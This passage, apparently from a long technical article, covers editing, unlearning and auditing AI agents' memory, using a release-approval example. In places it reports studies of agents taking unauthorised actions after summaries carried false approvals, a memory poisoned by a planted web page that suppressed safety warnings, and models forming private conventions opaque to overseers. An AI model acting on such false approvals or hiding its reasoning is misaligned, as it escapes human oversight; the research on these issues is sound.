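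He would have a clear advantage with a small folder, because he could read every file instead of relying on a search that returns 20 results. A large history would be harder. The histories in MemCut average 116,000 tokens, which would take about six hours to read, and a tired reader could easily miss that an anniversary booking helps to reveal who owns a consulting firm.

The steps for auditing Claude Code's files also apply here: find the notes, correct the index line and test the agent in a new session. A full removal needs a few more:

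1. Pause the agent and any background helpers, so that they don't rewrite the files during the edit.
2. If the old value must be unrecoverable, remove it from the logs, old versions, search indexes and backups as well.
3. Test the agent with indirect questions and guesses for it to confirm, as well as direct questions.
4. Check the files again after the next consolidation pass, in case the agent has derived the old belief from messages that remain.

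A trial release is still worth running, because BEMULA, MemCut and AfterDeleteBench test only how an agent answers questions, and its answers may not match whom it contacts.

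## Can one belief be removed from a model's weights?

Current methods can't reliably remove one belief from a model's weights. Researchers can change a model's answer to a question about one fact, and some techniques keep working after thousands of such changes. But the edited model often fails to apply the new fact to related questions, and training a model to forget something usually damages other knowledge too. A company can cleanly delete a separate memory module, but that removes everything in it.

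### What a correct edit has to do

In a text file, the Dana note is on a specific line, such as line 12 of `releases.md`. A model's weights have no separate place for it, because the weights that produce the answer "Dana" also affect answers about other people and procedures.

Suppose the release agent's model has learned through training that Dana approves releases, and Omar then takes over. A correct edit would have to do three things:

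- **Change the fact itself.** When someone asks who approves releases, the model answers "Omar".
- **Change what follows from it.** When the agent prepares Friday's release, it asks Omar. It also stops assuming that Dana decides what ships.
- **Leave the rest alone.** The model still knows that Dana wrote the test suite and maintains it.

Omar could make these corrections in text memory one note at a time and read the result, but he would have to test the model to find out whether an edit to its weights had worked.

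### How ROME edits a fact

Knowledge editing means changing a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential early method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

In "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", Kevin Meng and colleagues first looked for the parts of a model that matter most when it recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They then added noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle", and restored the original activations one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Apart from activations just before the answer, the ones that mattered most came from feed-forward modules in the middle layers, at the last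 token of the subject's name.

ROME treats a table of weights in one of these modules as a key-value store. The key is a list of numbers that represents the subject, and multiplying the table by the key gives a value, which carries information about that subject. To edit the release rule, the software would do the following:

1. **Find the key.** It runs the model on about 50 short texts that end with the subject, here "release approval", and averages the numbers that reach the table at the subject's last token.
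2. **Find a new value.** It searches for a value that would make the model answer "Omar" without changing its general idea of what release approval is.
3. **Change the table.** It calculates a change that makes the key produce the new value:

`new W = W + Λ × (C⁻¹k)ᵀ`

`Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)`

*W* is the original table, *k* is the subject's key and *v* is the new value, so *v* − *Wk* is the gap between the wanted value and the current one. *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia. Its inverse, *C*⁻¹, helps limit the damage to other facts. The small ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ (capital lambda) is a column, so the change is a column times a row (a rank-one change), as in the smallest LoRA module.

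An invented example with a table of four weights shows why other facts can change too. It leaves out *C* to keep the arithmetic simple:

```
W = (2  1)
    (0  3)
```

The key for "release approval" is (1, 0), so the table gives the value (2, 0). Suppose the value for "Omar" is (5, 1). The gap is (3, 1), and the change is:

```
(3)               (3  0)
(1)  ×  (1  0)  = (1  0)
```

Adding this to *W* affects three subjects differently:

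| Subject | Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release approval | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (5, 1) |
| Office parking | (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Urgent fixes | (0.6, 0.8) | (2.0, 2.4) | (3.8, 3.0) |

The value for office parking stays the same because its key has nothing in common with the edited key. The key for urgent fixes is partly similar to the edited key, so its value changes. This change helps if Omar now approves urgent fixes too, but does harm if someone else approves them.

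Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, each in a separate edit. The new answer became more likely than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was more likely than the false one in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing.

However, ROME edits a fact in only one direction. After the edit, the model might answer "Omar" to "Who approves releases?" and still list approving releases among Dana's duties, because the reverse direction needs a separate edit. The model may also produce made-up details that fit the new fact. When the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

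A successful edit doesn't prove that the model originally stored the fact in that layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports differences between where tracing locates facts and where editing works. An edit can also leave a recognisable mark. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how an inspector can identify the edited layer from the edit's rank-one pattern, and the kind of fact changed from the altered weights. This could help an auditor who suspects tampering, but it doesn't help find beliefs the model learned in ordinary training.

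### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether related facts change correctly after an edit. They counted only edits that had succeeded on the original question, and only related questions for which the model already knew the necessary facts. The table applies their six tests to the release agent and gives ROME's average accuracy on GPT-2, where the study reports one:

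| What the test checks | Release example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Another name for the subject | Omar also approves "new versions" | At least 86.8% |
| Facts that follow logically | Approving releases is now one of Omar's duties | 26.5% |
| Facts about the new answer | The release approver's email address is Omar's | 37.9% |
| Questions that lead to the edited fact | Omar approves the version due on Friday | 37.7% |
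| Other correct answers | The security team must still approve releases too | – |
| Other facts about the subject | Releases still need a full test run | 37.6% |

The lowest score for any model and method in the study was 86.8%. So an edit usually still works when a question uses another name for the same thing, but the model would probably get the question about Friday's version wrong.

The researchers examined 200 failed tests after using ROME on LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights. The model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of them, said something like "unknown" in 45%, and gave another wrong answer or unrelated text in the rest. The release agent might therefore contact nobody, or the wrong colleague, instead of Dana.

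Facts about popular subjects were harder to update consistently. When ROME edited facts in another model, GPT-J, the model's accuracy on the logical consequences of those edits was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Popular subjects are connected to more facts. The release rule might be too, in an agent that publishes software every week.

The best method in this study left the weights unchanged and put the new fact at the start of the prompt, in the form "Imagine that Omar would have been the release approver." On LLaMA, this beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points. It also works when a company can't access the model's weights.

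Another approach is to edit linked facts together. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) tested this on 200 questions that each required two to four steps of reasoning. The method scored 9.4% higher than its best competitor, and 15.8% higher on the four-step questions. But the researchers supplied the lists of facts to change and preserve, so for the release agent, someone would first have to work out that the model believes "Dana decides what ships".

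### Making thousands of edits

An agent that learns for years would need many edits, and each would alter weights that earlier edits had already changed. Early editing methods fail under these conditions. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, made many edits to Llama-3.1-8B, one at a time, and then tested the model. When they used a version of ROME modified for repeated edits, the model answered only 7.4% of the edited questions correctly.

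The table compares GLIME, the paper's own method, with AlphaEdit, a strong earlier method that tries to restrict each change to directions that don't affect existing knowledge. GLIME also trains on a few past edits each time, and on examples of good and bad responses to unrelated requests.

| Test | AlphaEdit | GLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Edited questions, with the correct words supplied | 91.2% | 93.7% |
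| Edited questions, answered freely | 60.4% | 83.0% |
| Reworded questions, answered freely | 51.4% | 80.0% |
| Unrelated questions, answered freely | 20.9% | 37.9% |
| Questions that need several steps | 7.9% | 18.4% |

The first row uses a common test called teacher forcing. The software supplies each correct word of the answer before the model predicts the next one, so an early mistake can't affect the rest. An agent doesn't get this help, and AlphaEdit's score fell by about 31 points without it. Even with GLIME, the model correctly answered fewer than one in five multi-step questions, such as whom to ask about Friday's release.

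*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made far more edits, up to 2 million in one model. For each edit, the software records an activation and the direction in which the model's output needs to change. It rescales both using running averages from all the edits so far, then calculates the new weights in one step. After 2 million edits, Llama-3-8B correctly answered 83.5% of the edited questions, 79.1% of the reworded ones and 78.1% of the unrelated ones. In another test, with 17,000 edits, it correctly answered 35.6% of multi-step questions.

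When Gu and colleagues stopped updating the running averages in a test with 20,000 edits, average accuracy on edited questions fell from 84.5% to 1.1%. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) explains that the rescaling limits the size of the changes and makes them point in nearly unrelated directions, so later edits interfere less with earlier ones. The model's general abilities barely changed after 20,000 edits, but the UltraEdit team didn't test them after 2 million.

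Results for the same method can differ widely between studies. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports that Llama-3 answered only 2% of edited questions correctly after 7,000 edits with AlphaEdit, while Gu and colleagues report 74% after 20,000 edits to a similar model. Gu and colleagues applied the edits in batches of 100, which may explain part of the gap. Jung and colleagues made their edits one at a time and saw AlphaEdit's performance drop sharply after about 3,000. Most of this research uses models with 7 or 8 billion weights. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026), which reports stable results over 10,000 edits, lists tests on larger models as future work.

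A high score may not mean the model has learned the new fact. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that adding ordinary task instructions to the prompt lowered the scores of every method tested. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) added negative questions, for which the edited answer is wrong. Models often gave that answer anyway, which suggests they had learned to produce a particular word whenever the subject came up. After such an edit, the release agent might answer "Omar" even to "Who isn't allowed to approve releases?"

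Models that reason before answering can also reject a new fact. In an example from *CRANE* (2026), a model received a photo of a Mexican university library and the false claim that it was an Oxford college. The model scored nearly perfectly under teacher forcing, but when it could reason freely, it recognised the library and dismissed the claim.

Other researchers update facts without changing the weights. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, retrieve the new fact as text and make the model's old answer less likely as it generates a response. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) stores facts in an external database. After facts in the database were changed, the model used the new versions to answer multi-step questions without retraining. Both approaches would leave the belief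 about Dana in the weights, but they give the agent a current fact that a person can read.

### Training a model to forget

Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain information. The surest way is to retrain it from scratch without that information, but this is too expensive for a large model. Most methods instead continue training the existing model, using a forget set of what it should lose and a retain set of what it should keep.

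Gradient difference uses the model's loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Ordinary training reduces the loss. Gradient difference reduces it on the retain set and increases it on the forget set:

`quantity to minimise = loss on retain set − loss on forget set`

The release agent's forget set might contain "Who approves releases? Dana", and the retain set would cover the test suite and other procedures. Because the loss on the forget set has no upper limit, training can keep making "Dana" less likely long after the model has stopped giving that answer, which can damage other knowledge.

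Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats "Dana" as an example of a bad answer. It trains the model to give "Dana" a lower probability than a frozen copy of the original model does. The updates shrink as the gap between the two probabilities grows, which reduces the risk of badly damaging the model. Neither method teaches the model to answer "Omar".

*Can Agents Truly Forget?* tested both methods on models that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The forget set held the 200 questions about ten of the authors. A third method, KL minimisation, also raises the loss on the forget set, but it tries to keep the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answers, from 0 to 100:

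| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: forget | Llama-3.1-8B: retain | Qwen3-8B: forget | Qwen3-8B: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 49.8 | 50.2 | 43.6 | 43.4 |
| Gradient difference | 43.5 | 48.7 | 20.9 | 32.0 |
| NPO | 27.0 | 34.4 | 21.9 | 24.7 |
| KL minimisation | 47.9 | 50.4 | 16.8 | 19.1 |

For each model, the method that removed the most also did the most damage. NPO cut Llama's forget score by 22.8 points and its retain score by 15.8, although the retain set covered entirely different authors. Gradient difference did much less damage to Llama but removed little.

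A wrong answer can share ordinary words with the correct one, so a forget score of 27.0 doesn't mean the model still knew 27% of the facts. The results table has no score for a model that never learned about these authors, which makes it hard to tell how much knowledge remained. The models also tended to invent a new answer instead of admitting they didn't know. A release agent that had unlearned Dana's role might confidently name someone who has never approved a release.

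### When the agent can look the fact up again

Even perfect unlearning wouldn't be enough if the agent could still find the fact elsewhere. It could retrieve "Dana must approve releases" from its notes, or find an old staff page through web search, and the model would then read the fact as part of its input. The agent could also save the fact in a new note.

*Can Agents Truly Forget?* tested this by giving the unlearned models a Mem0 memory store, a simulated web search, or both. With memory, the forget score rose in five of six cases. The clearest rise was for Qwen3-8B after KL minimisation, from 16.8 to 30.1 with memory alone and to 36.9 with both memory and search. Memory probably accounts for most of that rise, because the model used the search tool for only 0.5% of the questions.

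Web search alone lowered the average forget score from 29.7 to 12.9 and the average retain score from 34.9 to 17.3, so it didn't restore the answers. The scores fell partly because Qwen often returned empty replies, which are malfunctions rather than successful forgetting.

The experiment also doesn't establish what role memory played in bringing the answers back. According to a caption in the paper, the memory store and web pages had no records of the forgotten authors. If so, the higher scores can't have come from looking up the deleted facts. Memory may have led the model to use knowledge still in its weights, or simply to write answers with more of the expected words. The experiment does support testing the whole agent after unlearning.

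Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, call the movement of forgotten information between weights and memory "backflow". Their system cleans the memory first, so that the model doesn't relearn the information from it:

1. It blocks the chosen entries so that searches can't return them.
2. It follows links to summaries and other derived notes. It removes those that depend only on the blocked entries and keeps those with other sources.
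3. It deletes the entries and their vectors, and rebuilds the vector index once it has blocked more than 100 entries.
4. It trains the model to answer the forgotten questions as uncertainly as an untrained model would, while still answering the retained questions correctly.

The second step preserves more than Linera does, because Linera makes everything derived from a deleted entry unreadable. But a summary drawn from several sources could survive and still contain the belief about Dana.

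The researchers tested their method on a medical model with exam questions. They also ran an attack to identify which questions the system had previously held, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On one set, the method cut accuracy on 100 forgotten questions from 89.3% to 73.0% and the attack score from 0.637 to 0.552, without reducing accuracy on other questions. The attack score was 0.583 when they changed only the weights and 0.621 when they cleaned only the memory. The model could probably still answer many of the forgotten questions from its general medical knowledge, so 73% accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the method failed.

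A separate test changed only the memory and left the weights alone:

| Change to the memory | Accuracy on forgotten questions | Attack score |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the entries | 88.3% | 0.547 |
| Rebuilt the vector index | 82.7% | 0.518 |
| Rebuilt the whole memory from retained data | 72.0% | 0.502 |

Rebuilding the index removed more than half of the attacker's advantage, which fits the finding by Chakraborttii and colleagues that deleted vectors can remain in index files. Rebuilding everything worked better, and Wang and colleagues report that their full method scored 0.500, slightly better than a complete rebuild. That comparison may not be fair, because the table is described as covering 100 forgotten questions, but its figures for the full method are identical to those in another table for 1,000.

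### Deleting a whole adapter

A company can avoid editing shared weights by keeping each user's or project's memory in its own adapter, a removable module such as LoRA, and deleting the whole adapter. Nobody has to locate individual facts or choose a retain set, and other users' adapters keep working. This suits a request to delete everything the agent learned from one customer, as long as the company hasn't merged the adapter into the main weights and also deletes backups and any text copies.

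Dropping the release project's adapter doesn't suit the change from Dana to Omar. The adapter might hold the approval rule, the test procedure and the steps for publishing a version, mixed in the same numbers. Dropping it would remove Dana's role, but the agent would also no longer know how to publish. Editing the adapter would raise the same problems as editing the full model, on a smaller scale.

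If the company has kept the source texts, it can train a replacement adapter without the outdated note, which takes much less computation than retraining a large model. Wang and colleagues describe a similar, older form of unlearning that divides the training data into parts and retrains only where a deletion applies. But before training the replacement adapter, someone still has to find every text that states or implies that Dana approves releases, so the quality of the correction depends on a text search.

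A company could go further and give every fact its own adapter. *LadderEdit* (2026) points out that separate updates take more storage with every edit, while edits that share a fixed space leave less room for each other. In a test with 2,000 edits, about 80% worked with the smallest possible update, one column and one row for each table. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, that is 8,192 numbers per fact, so storage alone might not rule out separate adapters.

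Separate updates can be too narrow, though. A method called GRACE stores each edit separately and retrieves it when a question seems relevant. In *MEMOIR*'s comparison, GRACE answered all the edited questions correctly after 7,000 edits but only 31% of the reworded ones. Deleting one of these updates would remove one stored answer, but Omar would first have to find the update for "Dana decides what ships". Unless someone had saved its text, he would have only numbers to search.

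## Does readable memory show what actually drives the agent?

Readable memory shows only part of what drives an agent. The page a person sees may omit some of what the system has stored, the agent may ignore a note it was given, and a model may interpret the words differently from a human reader. Researchers learn more by removing or changing a note and running the task again. Such tests sometimes found that whole pages of advice had almost no effect, and in one case a single harmless-looking line changed many answers.

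### ChatGPT's memory summary

ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, kept a list of separate "saved memories" that users could open and edit. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new system in June 2026, explains that ChatGPT wrote these items only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which drew on past chats to supplement the list. The 2026 version can work without the list. It combines information from many conversations and updates it over time, and users get a readable summary page that they can correct. (Anthropic's process of the same name writes a store that a developer can read in full.)

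OpenAI gives staleness, correctness and scale as its reasons for the change. A saved memory about a trip to Singapore stays on the list after the trip, and ChatGPT may keep recommending restaurants there. Dreaming is meant to automatically change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The company also cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth of what it was.

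The new system works better in OpenAI's own tests. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the success rate for recalling facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The score for staying up to date rose from 52.2% to 75.1% in the last year. These figures measure ChatGPT's answers, so they don't show how closely the summary page matches what the model uses.

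ChatGPT's memory summary is incomplete by design. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* calls it a "high-level view" that may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or drawn from sources ChatGPT doesn't display individually. ChatGPT can also list sources below a response, such as a past chat or an email, but the help page warns that "Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response."

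Suppose Omar used ChatGPT to draft his release emails. The summary might say that he manages software releases but not mention Dana, even though ChatGPT still addresses approval requests to her. If the summary did mention her, he could select "Don't mention this again", but that only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring her up. To remove the information about her, he would have to delete it from the summary, any saved memories, and the chats, files and connected apps that contain it.

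Some users objected to losing control over individual items. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, Deltarune argued that an automatic summary can't preserve exact details, exceptions and priorities. Another user had saved precise working rules, such as patching drafts instead of rewriting them, and could no longer tell what ChatGPT had stored and what it was inferring. A third wrote, "Saved Memories are the database. Memory Summary is the dashboard." An OpenAI employee replied that the summary wasn't intended to replace saved memories, and users can switch back to the old list where that option is available. The thread shows what some committed users lost, but not how common the problem is.

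The old list gave users less control than these complaints suggest. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined the memories of 80 ChatGPT users and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without a detected command from the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that direct commands accounted for only 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates. ChatGPT therefore chose most of what was saved, but users could at least check the entries one by one.

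Willison raised a similar objection to ChatGPT's 2025 design, which automatically put details from earlier conversations at the start of each new one. He wanted to know what was going into the model's context so he could anticipate its effects. He preferred Claude's design at the time, which showed each search of past chats.

### Do agents follow what they have stored?

Even when a person can read every stored word, the agent may not act on it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that look up similar past tasks and use the old solutions as examples. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on networked devices. Each agent started with the same memory in every test, and the researchers varied what it saved afterwards:

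| What the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a model judged successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that matched the known correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Xiong and colleagues found that an agent's output resembled a stored output more closely when the new task was more similar to the stored one, a pattern they call experience-following. It applies to mistakes too, since an agent can copy a bad solution, save the result and copy it again later. Similar tasks often have similar answers anyway, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that the agent was copying. The researchers got stronger evidence by replacing the driving agent's saved outputs with correct ones. The agent that saved everything did better with the corrected memory, and its advantage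 grew over time.

Some stored examples looked relevant but had little influence. When the researchers deleted examples that had repeatedly led to poor results, the hospital agent's accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7%. Many of the deleted examples closely matched the new tasks, but the agent's answers hadn't resembled them. The effect of deletion also depended on how well the examples were judged. When a language model chose which ones to delete, the network agent's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%.

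Experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents follow general lessons much less closely than worked examples. This was true even of ReasoningBank, a system that stored lessons but no worked examples. Its success rate on web tasks fell when the researchers removed the lessons, but barely changed when they scrambled them. The lessons seemed to help even when the agent didn't use their content, perhaps because any block of text in that position changed how the agent worked.

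The researchers suggest several explanations. Many lessons were too vague to guide a particular action. An analysis of how much each part of the input contributed to the output gave the lessons consistently low scores, while the agent's latest steps in the current task scored highest. The model also already knew enough to answer some questions without memory. On one set of 100 questions, it answered 62 correctly with its memory intact and 65 after the researchers removed the contents of the worked examples. Larger models performed better overall but still made little use of the lessons.

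These experiments mainly compare success rates, so they could miss cases in which an agent took different steps and still succeeded. Also, the release agent's memory contains specific facts rather than general lessons or worked examples. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) is closer to that case. In 55 test episodes, the agent received the correct, most recent value from memory, but it acted on that value in only 30. So even if "Omar approves releases" is in the context window, the agent may not contact Omar.

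Often the right note never reaches the agent. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) found in a small evaluation that coding agents almost never chose to check their memory, although notes that the software inserted automatically always reached them. *Keep It InMind* (2026) describes facts that a search misses because they don't resemble the question. In its example, a system has stored a fact about a user that makes lilies dangerous, but nothing in a question about lilies points to it.

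The content of a note matters more in some tasks. *NavHarness* (2026) tested agents that navigate simulated buildings and can start a new attempt after getting stuck. The new attempt succeeded 56.1% of the time with the agent's own note about the task, 31.7% with an empty note and 35.0% with a note from another task. The comparison is rough because the agents didn't get stuck on exactly the same tasks in each condition. Still, a note about the current task seems more likely to affect the agent than general advice.

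### Harmless-looking lines with large effects

A person can read a note in an agent's memory and still fail to foresee its effect. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on the same 100 everyday questions, about subjects such as health, money and safety, while changing one part of the assistant's memory. Adding "Prefers short, simple answers" raised the share of answers that left out critical information from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Across the five models, 78% to 96% of the answers that left out critical information gave no sign that anything was missing.

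Most people who found that line in a memory list would probably leave it there. A more extreme preference, for very short answers without warnings, did more damage. In Cahyono's example, a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. Gemini answered "Under an eave or awning" and didn't mention the danger of carbon monoxide. It had saved this preference, which the user had never expressed, after summarising a web page where someone had planted it.

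*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) tested notes that are closer to the release example. One agent wrote a summary of its work, and a second agent continued from it. Some summaries contained false approvals, for instance because they mentioned a permission but left out its later withdrawal. In two sets of tests, the second agent took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs. After the researchers edited out the false approvals, the number fell to 7. Editing the same number of other sentences left it almost unchanged, at 25. Agents that received the full history took no unauthorised actions.

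That is good evidence that the false approvals caused many of the actions, at least for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. All ten summaries that became safer after editing came from it. In another set of tests, the number fell only from 17 to 11 out of 48, which could be chance.

The same text can also affect models differently. *REM* (2026) gave five coding models a memory of past work. It slightly helped the three weaker models, but the two strongest did worse with it. Claude Opus 4.8, one of those two, solved 39.4% of problems with the memory and 47.5% without it. The researchers mostly ran each model only once, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain. A company that switches its agent to a new model should still retest important notes, even if the notes haven't changed.

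### When the meaning shifts

Small changes of wording can remove information that a later reader needs. A user who says "I am working at Corvida" may have a temporary job, but a memory system may save this as "The user works at Corvida". *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on pairs of statements that differed only in this way. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model changed "is working" to "works" but left the matching "works" statement alone, and the reverse never happened. Mem0 made the same change to 49 of 128 statements, and Letta to 62 of 90.

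Models also differ in how they respond to the wording. GLM-5.2 acted without checking with the user for 64% of the "works" notes and 40% of the "is working" notes. The difference was smaller for Gemini 3 Flash, reversed for one model, and absent for others. A person who reads "Dana is approving releases" may understand that the arrangement is temporary, but can't assume that the agent will treat it that way.

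Repeated rewriting makes such changes worse. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed memories through several rounds of consolidation and found growing errors about when events happened and how certain they were. In one case, a woman's plan for an academy became a claim that she was already building it. When the researchers gave models a distorted memory instead of the correct one, failures on later tasks rose by 84 to 93 percentage points. Removing the memory raised failures only slightly more.

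A summary can also lose a decision. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, found a coding session in which an agent had chosen a solution but hadn't started building it when the context window filled up. When they restarted the session from that moment with the full history, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. It did so in 13 of 35 runs with a model-written summary, and in 24 of 35 with a record that kept all its visible messages word for word. In most of the runs where the agent changed course, it wrongly concluded that the original plan was impossible.

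The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which the model writing the summary didn't receive. A reader of the summary would have had no reason to suspect that a decision was missing. This was a single session, though Woolford and Suzuki found the same pattern when a second model continued the session.

None of these changes requires an intention to hide anything. Models may also give ordinary words meanings of their own. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), Jones, Lombardi and colleagues had pairs of players describe things to each other in a communication game. Pairs of AI models became more accurate while using shorter messages, as pairs of people did, but pairs of one person and one model failed to develop shared conventions. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers explicitly prompted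 models to develop their own variants of language, and models often understood these better than people did.

Training can also unintentionally produce strange wording. A commenter on *the unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. The commenter thinks the model's language drifted during training and doubts that the phrase is an efficient shorthand. Other researchers suspect that such phrases sometimes have meanings that depend on context.

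So private conventions and odd wording can arise without anyone training or prompting a model to produce them. But these studies covered games and reasoning text, not long-term memory, and none found an agent spontaneously hiding a message in ordinary-looking notes. For the release agent, lost details and false approvals are better-supported concerns.

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues argue that a model can use its reasoning text to carry information from one step to the next, even if that text is a poor explanation of what the model is doing. Similarly, an agent's notes might help it continue a task and still mislead a person who reads them as an account of its reasons.

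### Do people notice mistakes in memory?

Researchers don't seem to have measured how often people notice errors in a displayed memory. The *MemoSync* interviews, for example, didn't test how many false items developers could catch. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) interviewed users of AI companions, one of whom wanted to mark memories as outdated or incorrect, while another wanted the companion to ask before using them. These requests don't show whether users would spot a mistake.

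*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that users misremember which ideas and texts they produced with AI and which they produced alone. Someone checking a memory list could similarly mistake a model's inference for something they once said. A simple, direct test would be to add a few false entries to copies of people's real memory lists, ask them to review the lists, and count how many of the false entries they find.

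### What to check besides the text

The easiest extra check is to log exactly what the model receives, including which version of each note it gets and whether the note was shortened. If the release agent contacts Dana, Omar can see whether the note about his appointment was in the context window. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) used such records to examine 100 failed replies from a system that plays fictional characters. In 36 of them, the memory needed for a good reply had never reached the model. The log can't show that the agent used a note, because agents can ignore what they receive, as happened with the 25 values in *When Does Memory Help?*.

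Comparing a note with its source can reveal a missing date, condition or withdrawal, or something the agent left out altogether. In *The Agent Board* (2026), an agent wrote a note and then tried to finish a task using only that note. It succeeded in 20 of 20 runs with a short history, 15 of 20 with a longer one and 1 of 20 with the longest, because it increasingly omitted a fact it would need later. Panthi and colleagues recommend keeping the user's own words alongside the note, which makes comparing the note with its source much easier.

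To find out whether a note affects what the agent does, someone has to change it and rerun the task. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares a model's behaviour with a memory, without it and with an altered version. Omar could do the same in a test environment where the agent can't publish anything:

1. Run the release task 20 times with the note "Dana must approve releases".
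2. Remove the note and run the same task another 20 times.
3. Put the note back with an invented name, such as Priya, and run the task 20 more times.

If the agent contacts Dana in the first set, nobody in the second and Priya in the third, the note clearly determines whom the agent asks. Omar should record whom the agent contacts as well as whether it completes the task. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (2026) similarly argues that success on a task can't show whether a particular compaction summary did harm, so researchers need a matched run without that summary.

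The result can mislead if two notes support the same belief. Removing only "Dana must approve releases" or only "Dana decides what ships" may change nothing, because the agent still has the other note. Omar would need to remove both together. He also needs enough runs, because if the agent contacts Dana in none of 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (the 95% confidence limit). Repeating this for thousands of notes would take many runs, so it makes most sense for the few that control actions such as publishing software or spending money.

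## What does readability cost in performance?

Readable memory uses more tokens, but current tests don't show that it makes agents much less accurate. With strong models, systems that kept the original text have usually beaten systems that condensed it. Latent memory's only clear wins over text have come with small models that researchers trained for each task. Researchers don't seem to have compared the two using a leading model, and they rarely measure how easily a person could correct what an agent remembers.

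### What text costs to load

The usual argument is that text takes up space in the context window and loses detail when a model summarises it, while latent and parametric memory are compact but opaque. Suppose the release agent has 5,000 notes of 20 tokens each and calls its model 50 times while preparing a release:

| What the model receives on each call | Per call | Over 50 calls |
|---|---|---|
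| All the notes as text | 100,000 tokens | 5 million |
| All the notes as memory vectors | 11,700 vectors | 586,000 |
| A summary the length of 200 notes | 4,000 tokens | 200,000 |
| The ten notes a search returns | 200 tokens | 10,000 |
| Nothing, because the notes are in the weights | 0 | 0 |

The second row uses NextMem's rate of 15 vectors for every 128 tokens, and each vector takes up one input position, as a token does. Compression removes almost 90% of the input positions the notes take up, but an ordinary text search removes 99.8%. If the agent retrieves only ten notes, compressing them would save fewer than 9,000 positions over the whole task.

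Agents also spend turns and money looking for the right text. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that listing and searching files took up about 43% of agents' turns and 28% of their costs on benchmark tasks. File names that people can read help agents too. In the paper, agents made 3 to 6 searches per run when the files had plain names and were all in one folder, and 7 to 16 when the files had random IDs for names and were in nested folders.

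Tidy folders make searching more efficient without improving the answers much. *Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) found that organised folders roughly halved the resources needed to search large memories but didn't improve any agent's answers. In *Librarian Agents* (2026), moving all of an agent's files into one folder barely changed accuracy but increased the tokens the agent used to navigate from 3,635 to 5,497.

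### The LoCoMo dispute

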